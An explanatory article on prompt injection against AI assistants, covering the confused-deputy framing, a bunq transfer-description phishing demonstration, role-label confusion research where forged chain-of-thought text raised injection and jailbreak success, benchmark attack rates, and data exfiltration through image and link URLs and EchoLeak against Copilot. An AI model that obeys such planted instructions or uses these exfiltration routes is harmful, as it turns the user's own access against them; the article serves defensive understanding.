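# Prompt injection against AI assistants, and what changes when chat, code and agents share one application

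## What prompt injection is and how it turns an assistant against its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in that text as if they had come from its user or its developer. The text can be in an email, a shared document, a web page, a code repository or the description line of a bank transfer.

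The attacker needs no password or malware. The danger comes from the access people give their assistants. A chatbot without tools can at worst give its user a bad answer, but an assistant that can search a mailbox and send messages can carry out the attacker's instructions with the user's access.

### How an assistant works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Everything it works from at a given moment is in its context window, which Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* likens to a "working memory". The window is separate from the model's training data. Anthropic's user lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

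The user usually types very little of that text. Before the first message arrives, the application inserts the developer's instructions and any notes the assistant saved in earlier conversations. Later it adds documents, search results and emails.

To do anything beyond writing, the model needs tools. The developer supplies a list of operations, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web address or running a command, and describes the inputs each one takes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back into the context window as more text.

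An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. The software sends it the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with one or more tool calls. The software runs them and sends back the whole conversation with the results added. The model then calls another tool or finishes. The loop can repeat many times with nobody watching, unless the developer has required a person to approve certain steps.

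Anthropic's API passes tool results to the model in a message with the user role, inside a block with its own label. So when a mail tool fetches a stranger's email, the model receives it in the same sequence of text as the mailbox owner's request. Only labels distinguish the email from the request, and current models do not treat such labels as a firm boundary between instructions and data.

A connector lets an assistant read or act in another service, such as a mail account or a file store. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools from different makers into one assistant. With or without MCP, the assistant generally works with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft, when a user types a request into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, Copilot searches only the emails, chats and documents that the user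 is allowed to open. It then adds relevant text to the prompt and sends everything to the model.

That rule stops an employee from using Copilot to read the payroll file. It doesn't protect against hostile text in the employee's own inbox, because the employee is allowed to read that mail and so Copilot is too. If the model follows an instruction in that mail, it acts with the employee's permissions.

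### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to drop the task and print a phrase of Goodside's choosing, and the model printed the phrase. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the trick "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers were already building products this way, by appending a customer's text to a fixed instruction and sending the result to the model.

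The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that insert a visitor's input directly into a database command. Programmers prevent it by passing the command and the input separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their current design. According to *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, 2024), the company Preamble probably found the attack first but did not publicise it.

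Goodside's examples are direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. The first public attacks mostly embarrassed their victims. Within days of Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to talk about overthrowing the president.

Indirect injection reaches the model through content that it reads on the user's behalf. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier attackers had mostly worked in their own sessions with a model, but Greshake and colleagues studied prompts written by someone other than the user. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in the Edge browser. They found that text on the page could steer Bing Chat, even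 text hidden from human visitors.

They also describe how an attacker might deliver such text by leaving it on a website for a search to pick up, emailing it, or tricking users into pasting it in. Besides stolen data, they list phishing, false summaries of documents and search results, instructions that copy themselves from one assistant to the next, and denial of service, which makes the assistant unusable. Some of these harms were still predictions in 2023, since few assistants could yet send email by themselves.

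In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve the application. This lets the candidate give the model orders without an account on the recruiter's system or any direct access to it.

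Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the techniques overlap. A jailbreaker tries to get past the safety rules that a developer has trained into a model, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. Willison (2024) insisted that the two "are not the same thing", but usage still varies. Pillar Security, a security vendor, notes that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection.

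Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people mistake prompt injection for goading a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. Willison adds that developers who understand it this way dismiss it because they do not see a chatbot's recipe for napalm as their problem. But prompt injection can also make an assistant forward a customer's mail to a stranger, which plainly is their problem.

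### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

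Anyone who ran the compiler could choose a file to receive its debugging output. One user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every part of the system had worked as its designers intended. Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its own permissions and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. It was a confused deputy, a program that acted for others with powers they lacked and mixed up whom it was acting for. Hardy proposed that users hand over a "capability", a token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it, so that they could pass on only the rights they already had.

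An assistant under indirect injection is a confused deputy, but the roles differ from those in the Tymshare case. There, the person running the compiler could use the compiler's own permissions. In indirect injection, an outsider can use the permissions of the person running the assistant just by leaving text where the assistant will find it.

David C recommends thinking about prompt injection in these terms, but calls language models "inherently confusable". Hardy could fix the compiler by requiring it to specify which authority it was using for each write. A language model has no obvious place for that fix, because it receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens. David C infers that designers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but probably cannot eliminate them. Because this argument depends on how present models work, David C says only that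 injection "may never" be fully curable.

### A two-cent bank transfer

A small example from bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows the whole mechanism of prompt injection. Bunq's app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about the customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant and found that a transfer of €0.02 could turn it into a channel for phishing, the attempt to trick people into revealing their login details. This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41's account describes no attack on real customers.

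| Step | What the customer sees | What text the model has | Whose authority is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends €0.02 and writes instructions into the description field | At most, a tiny incoming payment | None yet | The attacker's own: anyone with the account number can send money and describe it |
| The customer opens the app and asks about recent transactions | Their own question | The developer's instructions and the question | The customer's |
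| The assistant's software fetches the transactions | Nothing new | The same, plus the transaction list with the attacker's description in it | The customer's right to read the account |
| The model writes its answer | A request to log in again, apparently from the bank | The same | The customer's access to account details, and the bank's good name |

The attacker acts only in the first row. After that, the customer asks a routine question, the software fetches the records it should, and the bank's own app displays the result. The message can mention real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email could hardly do. The last row also involves customers' trust in their bank's app, a form of authority that no permission system records. Greshake and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, suggesting that people might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email. The German banking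 association now gives consumers a similar warning in Dang's *Prompt Injection*, which says that an AI that suddenly asks for personal information may be passing on a criminal's instructions.

The bank's filters caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed a subtler one because it looked like ordinary transaction data on its own. The text became harmful only when the assistant combined it with the rest of its context to write an answer.

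Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank: keeping unnecessary description fields out of the context window, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the answers, and monitoring the assistant for unusual behaviour. By the time the post appeared on 29 April 2026, the two companies had confirmed together that the bank's changes fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 also has a version of the post that does not name the bank.

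Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that filters alone fall short. It also doesn't report how often the attack worked. The injection by itself took nothing from anyone, since a customer would still have had to believe the message and act on it.

### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

Willison's 2025 essay offers a simple test of whether an assistant is exposed to data theft. The test is whether it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If it has all three, an attacker who gets text in front of it may be able to make it fetch the private data and send it out, which is called exfiltration. The attack may not work every time, because models do not always behave the same way.

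The way stolen data gets out is the easiest part of the attack to overlook. Willison counts any tool that makes a web request, and even a link the user might click, as a way out, because the address can carry the stolen text. GitHub's official MCP server, which connects assistants to the code-hosting site, provided everything the attack needs. It let an assistant read public issues that anybody can file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could leak the private code.

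More often, users create the combination themselves. For example, a mail connector gives the assistant private data and text from strangers, and a web browser from another company gives it a way to send that data out. Neither vendor designed the combination or is well placed to fix it.

Willison's essay lists 17 products and features where researchers reported this sort of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the channel that sent data to the attacker. This prevents the theft, but the model is still just as likely to follow the planted instruction.

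Prompt injection can do plenty of harm without sending any data out. Suppose an agent that has permission to delete files or change figures in a spreadsheet reads a hostile document. It could follow an instruction in the document to do either, and the attacker would not need to receive anything back. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and that "even nastier risks" lie outside it.

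The occasion for that remark was Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the third element. Meta's rule is that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

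"Changing state" means altering anything that lasts, such as a file, a setting or a bank balance. An agent that needs everything on the list should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Willison liked Meta's rule, but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* he objected that its diagram wrongly marked one pairing as safe. Untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do damage even without private data. Meta excludes what it calls "lower consequence outcomes", and gives misinformation in the agent's answer as an example. The bunq demonstration does not fit that description well, because although it only produced a false statement in an answer, a customer who believed it could have handed over their login details. The trifecta is a good test for theft, but an assistant that passes it may still be sabotaged or made to deceive its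 user.

### Attack surface and reach

An assistant's exposure depends on how easily an attacker can get text to it and on what the attacker gains if the text works. The attack surface, which covers the first factor, is all the points where an attacker can put text before the assistant or influence what it does. Vissers and Van hamme hold that every untrusted source of data that enters the context window becomes part of this surface. At bunq, a payment reference was one such source, though few developers think of it as an entrance to their system.

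Reach, which security companies often call "blast radius", is the data and actions available to the attacker after a single successful injection. David C suggests estimating it by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, stresses that an agent carries out injected instructions "with the user's privileges", so an attack's reach grows with the user's access, and the same email does more damage in a finance director's mailbox than in a trainee's.

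Writers on prompt injection often don't distinguish an assistant's attack surface (the ways an attacker can get in) from its reach (what the attacker can then do). Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that each ability designers add to an agent beyond those of a chatbot gives attackers a larger surface. Strictly speaking, that fits a tool for reading web pages, but a tool for making payments mainly adds reach, because it gives an attacker something new to do and hardly any new way in.

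Two of Meta's hypothetical designs show that how easily attackers can reach an assistant is separate from how much harm they can do through it. One is a research assistant that can browse any website, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) where the user is not logged in to anything. Almost anyone on the internet can put text in front of it, but a successful attacker gains very little. The other is a coding agent that has access to a company's live systems and reads only material whose authorship the company has checked. An outsider will struggle to put text in front of it, but one who succeeds could do serious harm.

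The bunq assistant was closer to the research assistant. An attacker could get in with two cents and an account number, but the demonstrated attack reached only the customer's own account details and screen. A mail connector is both easy to get into and dangerous once compromised. Every incoming message is a possible way in, and an attacker who succeeds could reach years of old correspondence and send more in the user's name.

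## Why language models obey text they were only asked to read, and how often

The bunq assistant should have treated the description on the two-cent payment as information to report, but it followed the instructions in it. To avoid that mistake, a model has to track who wrote each part of its context window and how much authority that person has. Models learn to do this in training, but only imperfectly.

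### Labels in the same stream as the text

Applications use role labels to mark the parts of a context window. The "system" label introduces the developer's instructions, and other labels introduce the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. Many recent models also have a role for their chain of thought, the working notes they write before answering. The application adds the labels, and a user can't normally type a genuine one, but the model receives each label as just a few more tokens.

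The labels that mark where each part of a prompt comes from began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recount that early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model might follow a question with another question. People got answers by writing the prompt like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. Model makers later replaced the names with formal labels and came to rely on them for security too. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns.

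This training gives a model a strong tendency to favor the higher-ranking text, but it doesn't add a check outside the model. An operating system decides whether a program can open a file by comparing the request with a list of permissions, and no wording inside the file can change the result. A language model has no such list, so the label is one clue among many about how to treat a passage, and other clues can outweigh it.

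### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In December 2025 David C warned security professionals against treating prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection because, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete fix.

That cure is called a parameterised query. A website that looks up customers by name first sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command. When the name arrives, the database uses it only as a value to look up. No input can become part of the command, so the programmer doesn't need to guess what attackers might type.

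To use this fix, a language model would need a separate input for data. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model uses all the text so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, and a stranger's email enters that calculation in the same way as the user's request.

An assistant is useful only if the text it reads affects what it writes. It couldn't summarise an email otherwise, whereas a database can store a name without interpreting it. Users also sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, for example to install a program by working through its manual. The manual is then both data and instructions, and only the user's intention distinguishes the steps to follow from a line that an attacker has added.

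Developers can still make injection harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions, marking outside text more clearly, or checking for attacks before the model acts. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that lacks one. A list of forbidden phrases is the least promising approach, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

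SQL injection became publicly known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Developers adopted better habits after a decade of breaches, and the attack is now rare. David C fears that AI applications will suffer a similar wave of breaches.

### When style outweighs the label

David C's argument doesn't show how much the labels achieve in practice. To measure that, Ye and colleagues examined whether models resist injections because they recognize where the text came from or because they saw similar attacks in training. A model that recognizes the source can ignore a web page's commands however they are worded, while one that has only learned what attacks look like is exposed to every new kind.

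A model that obeys a web page may have misidentified the text as coming from its user, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone can't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the models. A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one particular fact from those numbers.

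In real conversations, text with the user label also tends to sound like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the label. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels in turn. The words were identical every time, so the probe could learn only how the label changes the hidden state.

For any token *t* with hidden state *h*, the probe then gives a probability for each role. The probability that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning is

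CoTness(*t*) = P(chain of thought | *h*),

and "Userness" and "Toolness" are the same measure for user messages and tool results.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on an ordinary two-turn conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's text 3% and the final answers 5%. When they removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside the user label, which should have turned all of it into user text, but the reasoning again scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

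A repeat of the test on four models, using 200 real conversations, relabelled users' messages as tool results. An injected command similarly sounds like a user but arrives through a tool. If the labels determined Userness, it should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never rose above 20%.

Attackers can exploit this confusion. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on five of the six OpenAI models they tested, and in 26% on the sixth. When they added hidden text that imitated the model's private reasoning, the command succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on every model.

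The imitation also worked as a jailbreak. The same six models had complied with at most 4% of a standard set of 313 harmful requests. The forged reasoning raised compliance to more than 80% for three older or smaller models, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family.

Two variations on the jailbreak test suggest that the forgeries succeeded mainly because of their style. Replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one lowered the success rate only from 63% to 60%. But when Ye and colleagues had another model reword the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the typical phrasing of machine reasoning, the rate fell from 61% to 10%.

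They also checked the idea on ordinary injections, which contain no imitation reasoning. They framed one fixed command in 212 ways and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The probe measured the command's Userness before the model wrote anything. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

The rewording test is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because Ye and colleagues deliberately changed the style and the attacks succeeded less often. But rewording can also change other features of a text, and the results for the 212 framings show only that Userness and attack success rise together. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues attacked the GPT-5 models without access to their internals, so their account of what happens inside larger commercial models is an extrapolation.

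They conclude that current defences rely on memorised attack patterns. They grant that this works "to a point", but point out that a model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat its own user's requests the same way. The model's guess about what looks dangerous then starts to replace the user's decision.

### Can a model judge hostile text safely?

Data scientist Håkon Måløy reported in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) that instructions hidden in a Word document could copy themselves into new documents through Microsoft's Copilot. Måløy also argues that having the model check each document for hidden instructions before it does anything else fails because "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection," as quoted in TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. An assistant must take in a document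 to find out whether it is relevant or hostile. By the time it decides, the document is in the same context window as the user's request and has already affected the decision.

A model has to read text to judge it, so the text can influence the judgement, but it doesn't necessarily control it. People also have to read a fraudulent letter to recognise it, and most such letters fail. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier attributes people's resistance partly to the institutions they work in. Fast-food workers, for instance, have procedures, approvals and set ways to escalate a problem. A customer with a convincing story may persuade the cashier but still need approval from a manager, who has not heard the story in the same way.

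A developer can imitate this by having a second model, with no tools, do the inspection and return only a verdict. The second model also reads the hostile text, so Måløy's point applies to it too, but the attacker now needs one text that both gets past the second model and steers the assistant. The second model also has less context, which is how the subtler injection got past bunq's filters.

Ye and colleagues suggest a detector that would compare the role a label assigns to a passage with the role a probe reads from the model's hidden state. If the probe identified text from a web page as the user's own words, the detector could raise an alarm before the model writes anything. They leave this as an open question. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for text that steers the model without triggering an alarm.

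So Måløy's argument means that no inspector that works by reading can guarantee that the text has not swayed it. The argument doesn't show how often an inspector will fail, and it would still hold if a detector missed only one attack in a thousand. Whether that rate counts as reliable depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Måløy had several. Microsoft tried twice to fix the Word flaw, and although the first attempt stopped the original wording, Måløy got a version of the attack through after each.

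### How testers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, was an early standard test. It gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated settings, such as an email client, an online bank and a travel booking service, and plants injections in the data that the tools return. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated setting to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money was transferred. It also checks whether the agent finished the user's task, because otherwise an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

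A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a test as models learn to resist those particular attacks. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that its models have "saturated most public benchmarks". High benchmark scores can mislead. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers reached success rates of 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark results.

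Testers have therefore turned to public competitions to break current models. The security company Gray Swan ran one and then built a new benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, operating a computer and using tools, with goals such as stealing private data, destroying data and making payments the user didn't want. The final set has 1,130 distinct attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models.

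Anthropic published these results with Opus 5 in 2026. They show the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | Developer | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
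| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | – | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it may have put its own models at a disadvantage by testing them without extra safeguards while testing the others through their public services, which may include some. Anthropic warns that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the people who wrote the attacks had developed them partly against that model.

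In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

These figures are for models from mid-2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out later, on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

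The competition attacks also stay the same when they are used to test a new model. To approximate an attacker who learns from failure, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks over many rounds. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the target's exact set-up and risks discovery with every attempt.

Attack success rates in the adaptive tests vary a great deal with the agent's task, so a claim that a model resists a certain percentage of injections means little unless it specifies the task. Without added safeguards and with extended thinking (extra reasoning before the model acts), attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a web browser. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 0.93% in the browser but 2.25% when it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate for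 Mythos 5 was 0.82%. Extended thinking did not help consistently. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but was associated with a higher rate in the browser, 31.5% compared with 17.8% without it.

In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, and for Opus 5 it chose environments in which the model always saw the attack. This is a sensible way to test a model, but a user's risk also depends on whether the hostile page comes up in a search, which these rates don't measure.

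### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it is about 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. An attacker who can send email for almost nothing may be able to afford a thousand attempts.

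Real attempts are seldom independent, though, and the measured figures usually come out lower than the formula. Gray Swan tested the older Claude Opus 4.5 with especially strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. (The measured 63% matches the figure in the 1% example by coincidence.)

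The average success rate of a single attack can give too high an estimate for repeated attacks, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in nine out of ten scenarios and succeed 10% of the time in the tenth. The average rate is 1%. A hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed in the tenth scenario but never in the others, so an attacker who faces one of the ten at random has about a 10% chance of success. Treating the hundred attempts as independent, each with a 1% chance, would give 63%.

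The adaptive tests of Opus 5 show this clustering. The last column below gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt would have succeeded if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, calculated by applying the formula to the overall rate. All results are for the model with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Number the formula predicts |
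|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 41 |

When the model operated a computer, attacks succeeded in only one of the fourteen scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The average across all fourteen was 0.54%, which is too high for thirteen of them and far too low for the other. A company that deploys such an agent would want to know whether its own use resembles the weak scenario.

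Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. Someone who studies each failure and improves the next attempt may do better than the formula predicts from the first attempt's rate. But resending a failed message may achieve very little, and a burst of failures may alert the defender. David C recommends that developers watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

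When one attacker targets many people, even a low success rate can produce many successes. If 100,000 assistants read the same hostile text and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker can expect 200 successes on average. That average holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but assistants that run the same model in similar conditions may mostly resist together or fail together, so the actual number could be zero or several thousand. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that one hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker picking a target.

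### Six thousand emails and no leak

A public challenge in 2026 seemed more reassuring. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test assistant with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and gave it an email address and a file containing a secret. Anyone could email the assistant to try to make it reveal the secret, and a sponsor offered a bounty. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about fifteen lines of security instructions telling it never to disclose credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere in response to an email.

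In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reported on 20 February that 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails in three days and none had extracted the secret. They forged support tickets, impersonated administrators and wrote in several languages. By the time Willison (2026) described the challenge in June, 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts, and the secret still had not leaked. The emails had cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage and led Google to suspend the account.

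The 6,000 failed emails were not independent samples of the attacks an assistant might face. If they had been, they would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Most senders made a single attempt and couldn't build on a reply. After a few hundred attacks the assistant began to skip emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant in a normal mailbox gets no such warning, and it can't be useful if it dismisses most of its mail as hostile. The challenge also didn't check, as AgentDojo does, whether the agent still did its job.

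Willison took the result as a sign that the labs' training against injection is working, but he still advised against deploying an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage. He reasoned that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

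VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without added safeguards. When the model used extended thinking and operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those tests let an attacker keep trying and adapting, which few of the people emailing Irarrázaval's assistant did. Irarrázaval considered someone who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant more dangerous than someone who sent twenty variations at once.

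## How hijacked office assistants have leaked private data

The people who emailed Irarrázaval's test assistant tried to make it reveal a secret. Researchers have extracted private data from finished products, including assistants that Microsoft, Google and Atlassian sell to companies. These assistants can search an employee's mail and files, including those that outsiders routinely send. The leaks in this section were all researchers' demonstrations, and none of the published accounts describes an attack on a real customer.

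Most of these leaks follow the same sequence. An attacker gets text into something the assistant can search, such as a mailbox or a shared folder. When the user makes an ordinary request, perhaps for a summary of a project, the assistant retrieves the attacker's text along with the genuine material. It follows the planted instructions and gathers private information the user never asked for. It then writes that information into a web address, which either the user's browser or the assistant requests.

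Some attackers can shorten the sequence with a link that opens the assistant and enters their text as the user's request. Once the user clicks the link, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask a question. The data still leaves through a request for a web page or an image.

### How an image or a link can carry data out

A web address can carry text as well as the location of a page. When someone searches a shop's website for boots, the browser often sends the word "boots" to the shop as part of the address of the results page. The shop's server usually logs every address that browsers request. So anyone who runs a server can collect text from a stranger's browser if the browser requests an address on that server with the text in it. The page doesn't have to exist, because the request alone delivers the text.

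A hijacked assistant can put the subject line of a private email into a web address on the attacker's server and show that address to the user as a link. Clicking the link sends the subject line to the attacker.

An image can leak data without the user clicking anything. When a formatted answer in a chat window refers to an image on another server, the browser fetches it automatically. Marketing companies use the same behaviour to learn when someone has opened an email. A hijacked assistant puts the stolen text in the image's address, so the browser sends the text to the attacker's server when it requests the image, and the user may notice only a broken image.

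Assistants that can open web pages can also leak data through the addresses they visit. The model calls its page-reading tool with an address that contains the stolen text, and the request goes out from the vendor's servers. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against OpenAI's Deep Research tool in ChatGPT, invisible instructions in an email made the tool look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and then visit an attacker's address that contained the data. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might see no trace of such a theft.

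Vendors try to close these exits. They can remove links to outside websites from the assistant's answers. They can also give the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images. The browser then won't request images from an attacker's server, because the server isn't on the list.

But some approved sites will fetch other addresses on request, for instance to show a preview. The browser contacts the approved site, which then contacts the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen text. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery and knew about it long before AI assistants existed. Researchers have used it twice to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

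### EchoLeak, a leak by email

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs' own account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study that draws heavily on Aim Labs' research.

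The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not an account at the company or access to Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker's email had to get past the spam filter, which was likely because it contained only text, and the employee had to use Copilot at least occasionally. Copilot also had to retrieve the email. It retrieves only material that seems relevant to the user's question, so an email on one narrow subject might never enter the context window. Aim Labs found a way to make the email seem relevant to questions on a range of office subjects.

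Microsoft had several protections, including a classifier that looked for injections before any text reached the model. Microsoft calls indirect injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. Ravia considers such a message inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because it reads like a request to a colleague. Bunq's filters had the same difficulty.

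Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative notation that looks the same on the screen. This gave Aim Labs an attack that worked if the user clicked the link. The filter had the same gap for images, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, which the browser would load without a click.

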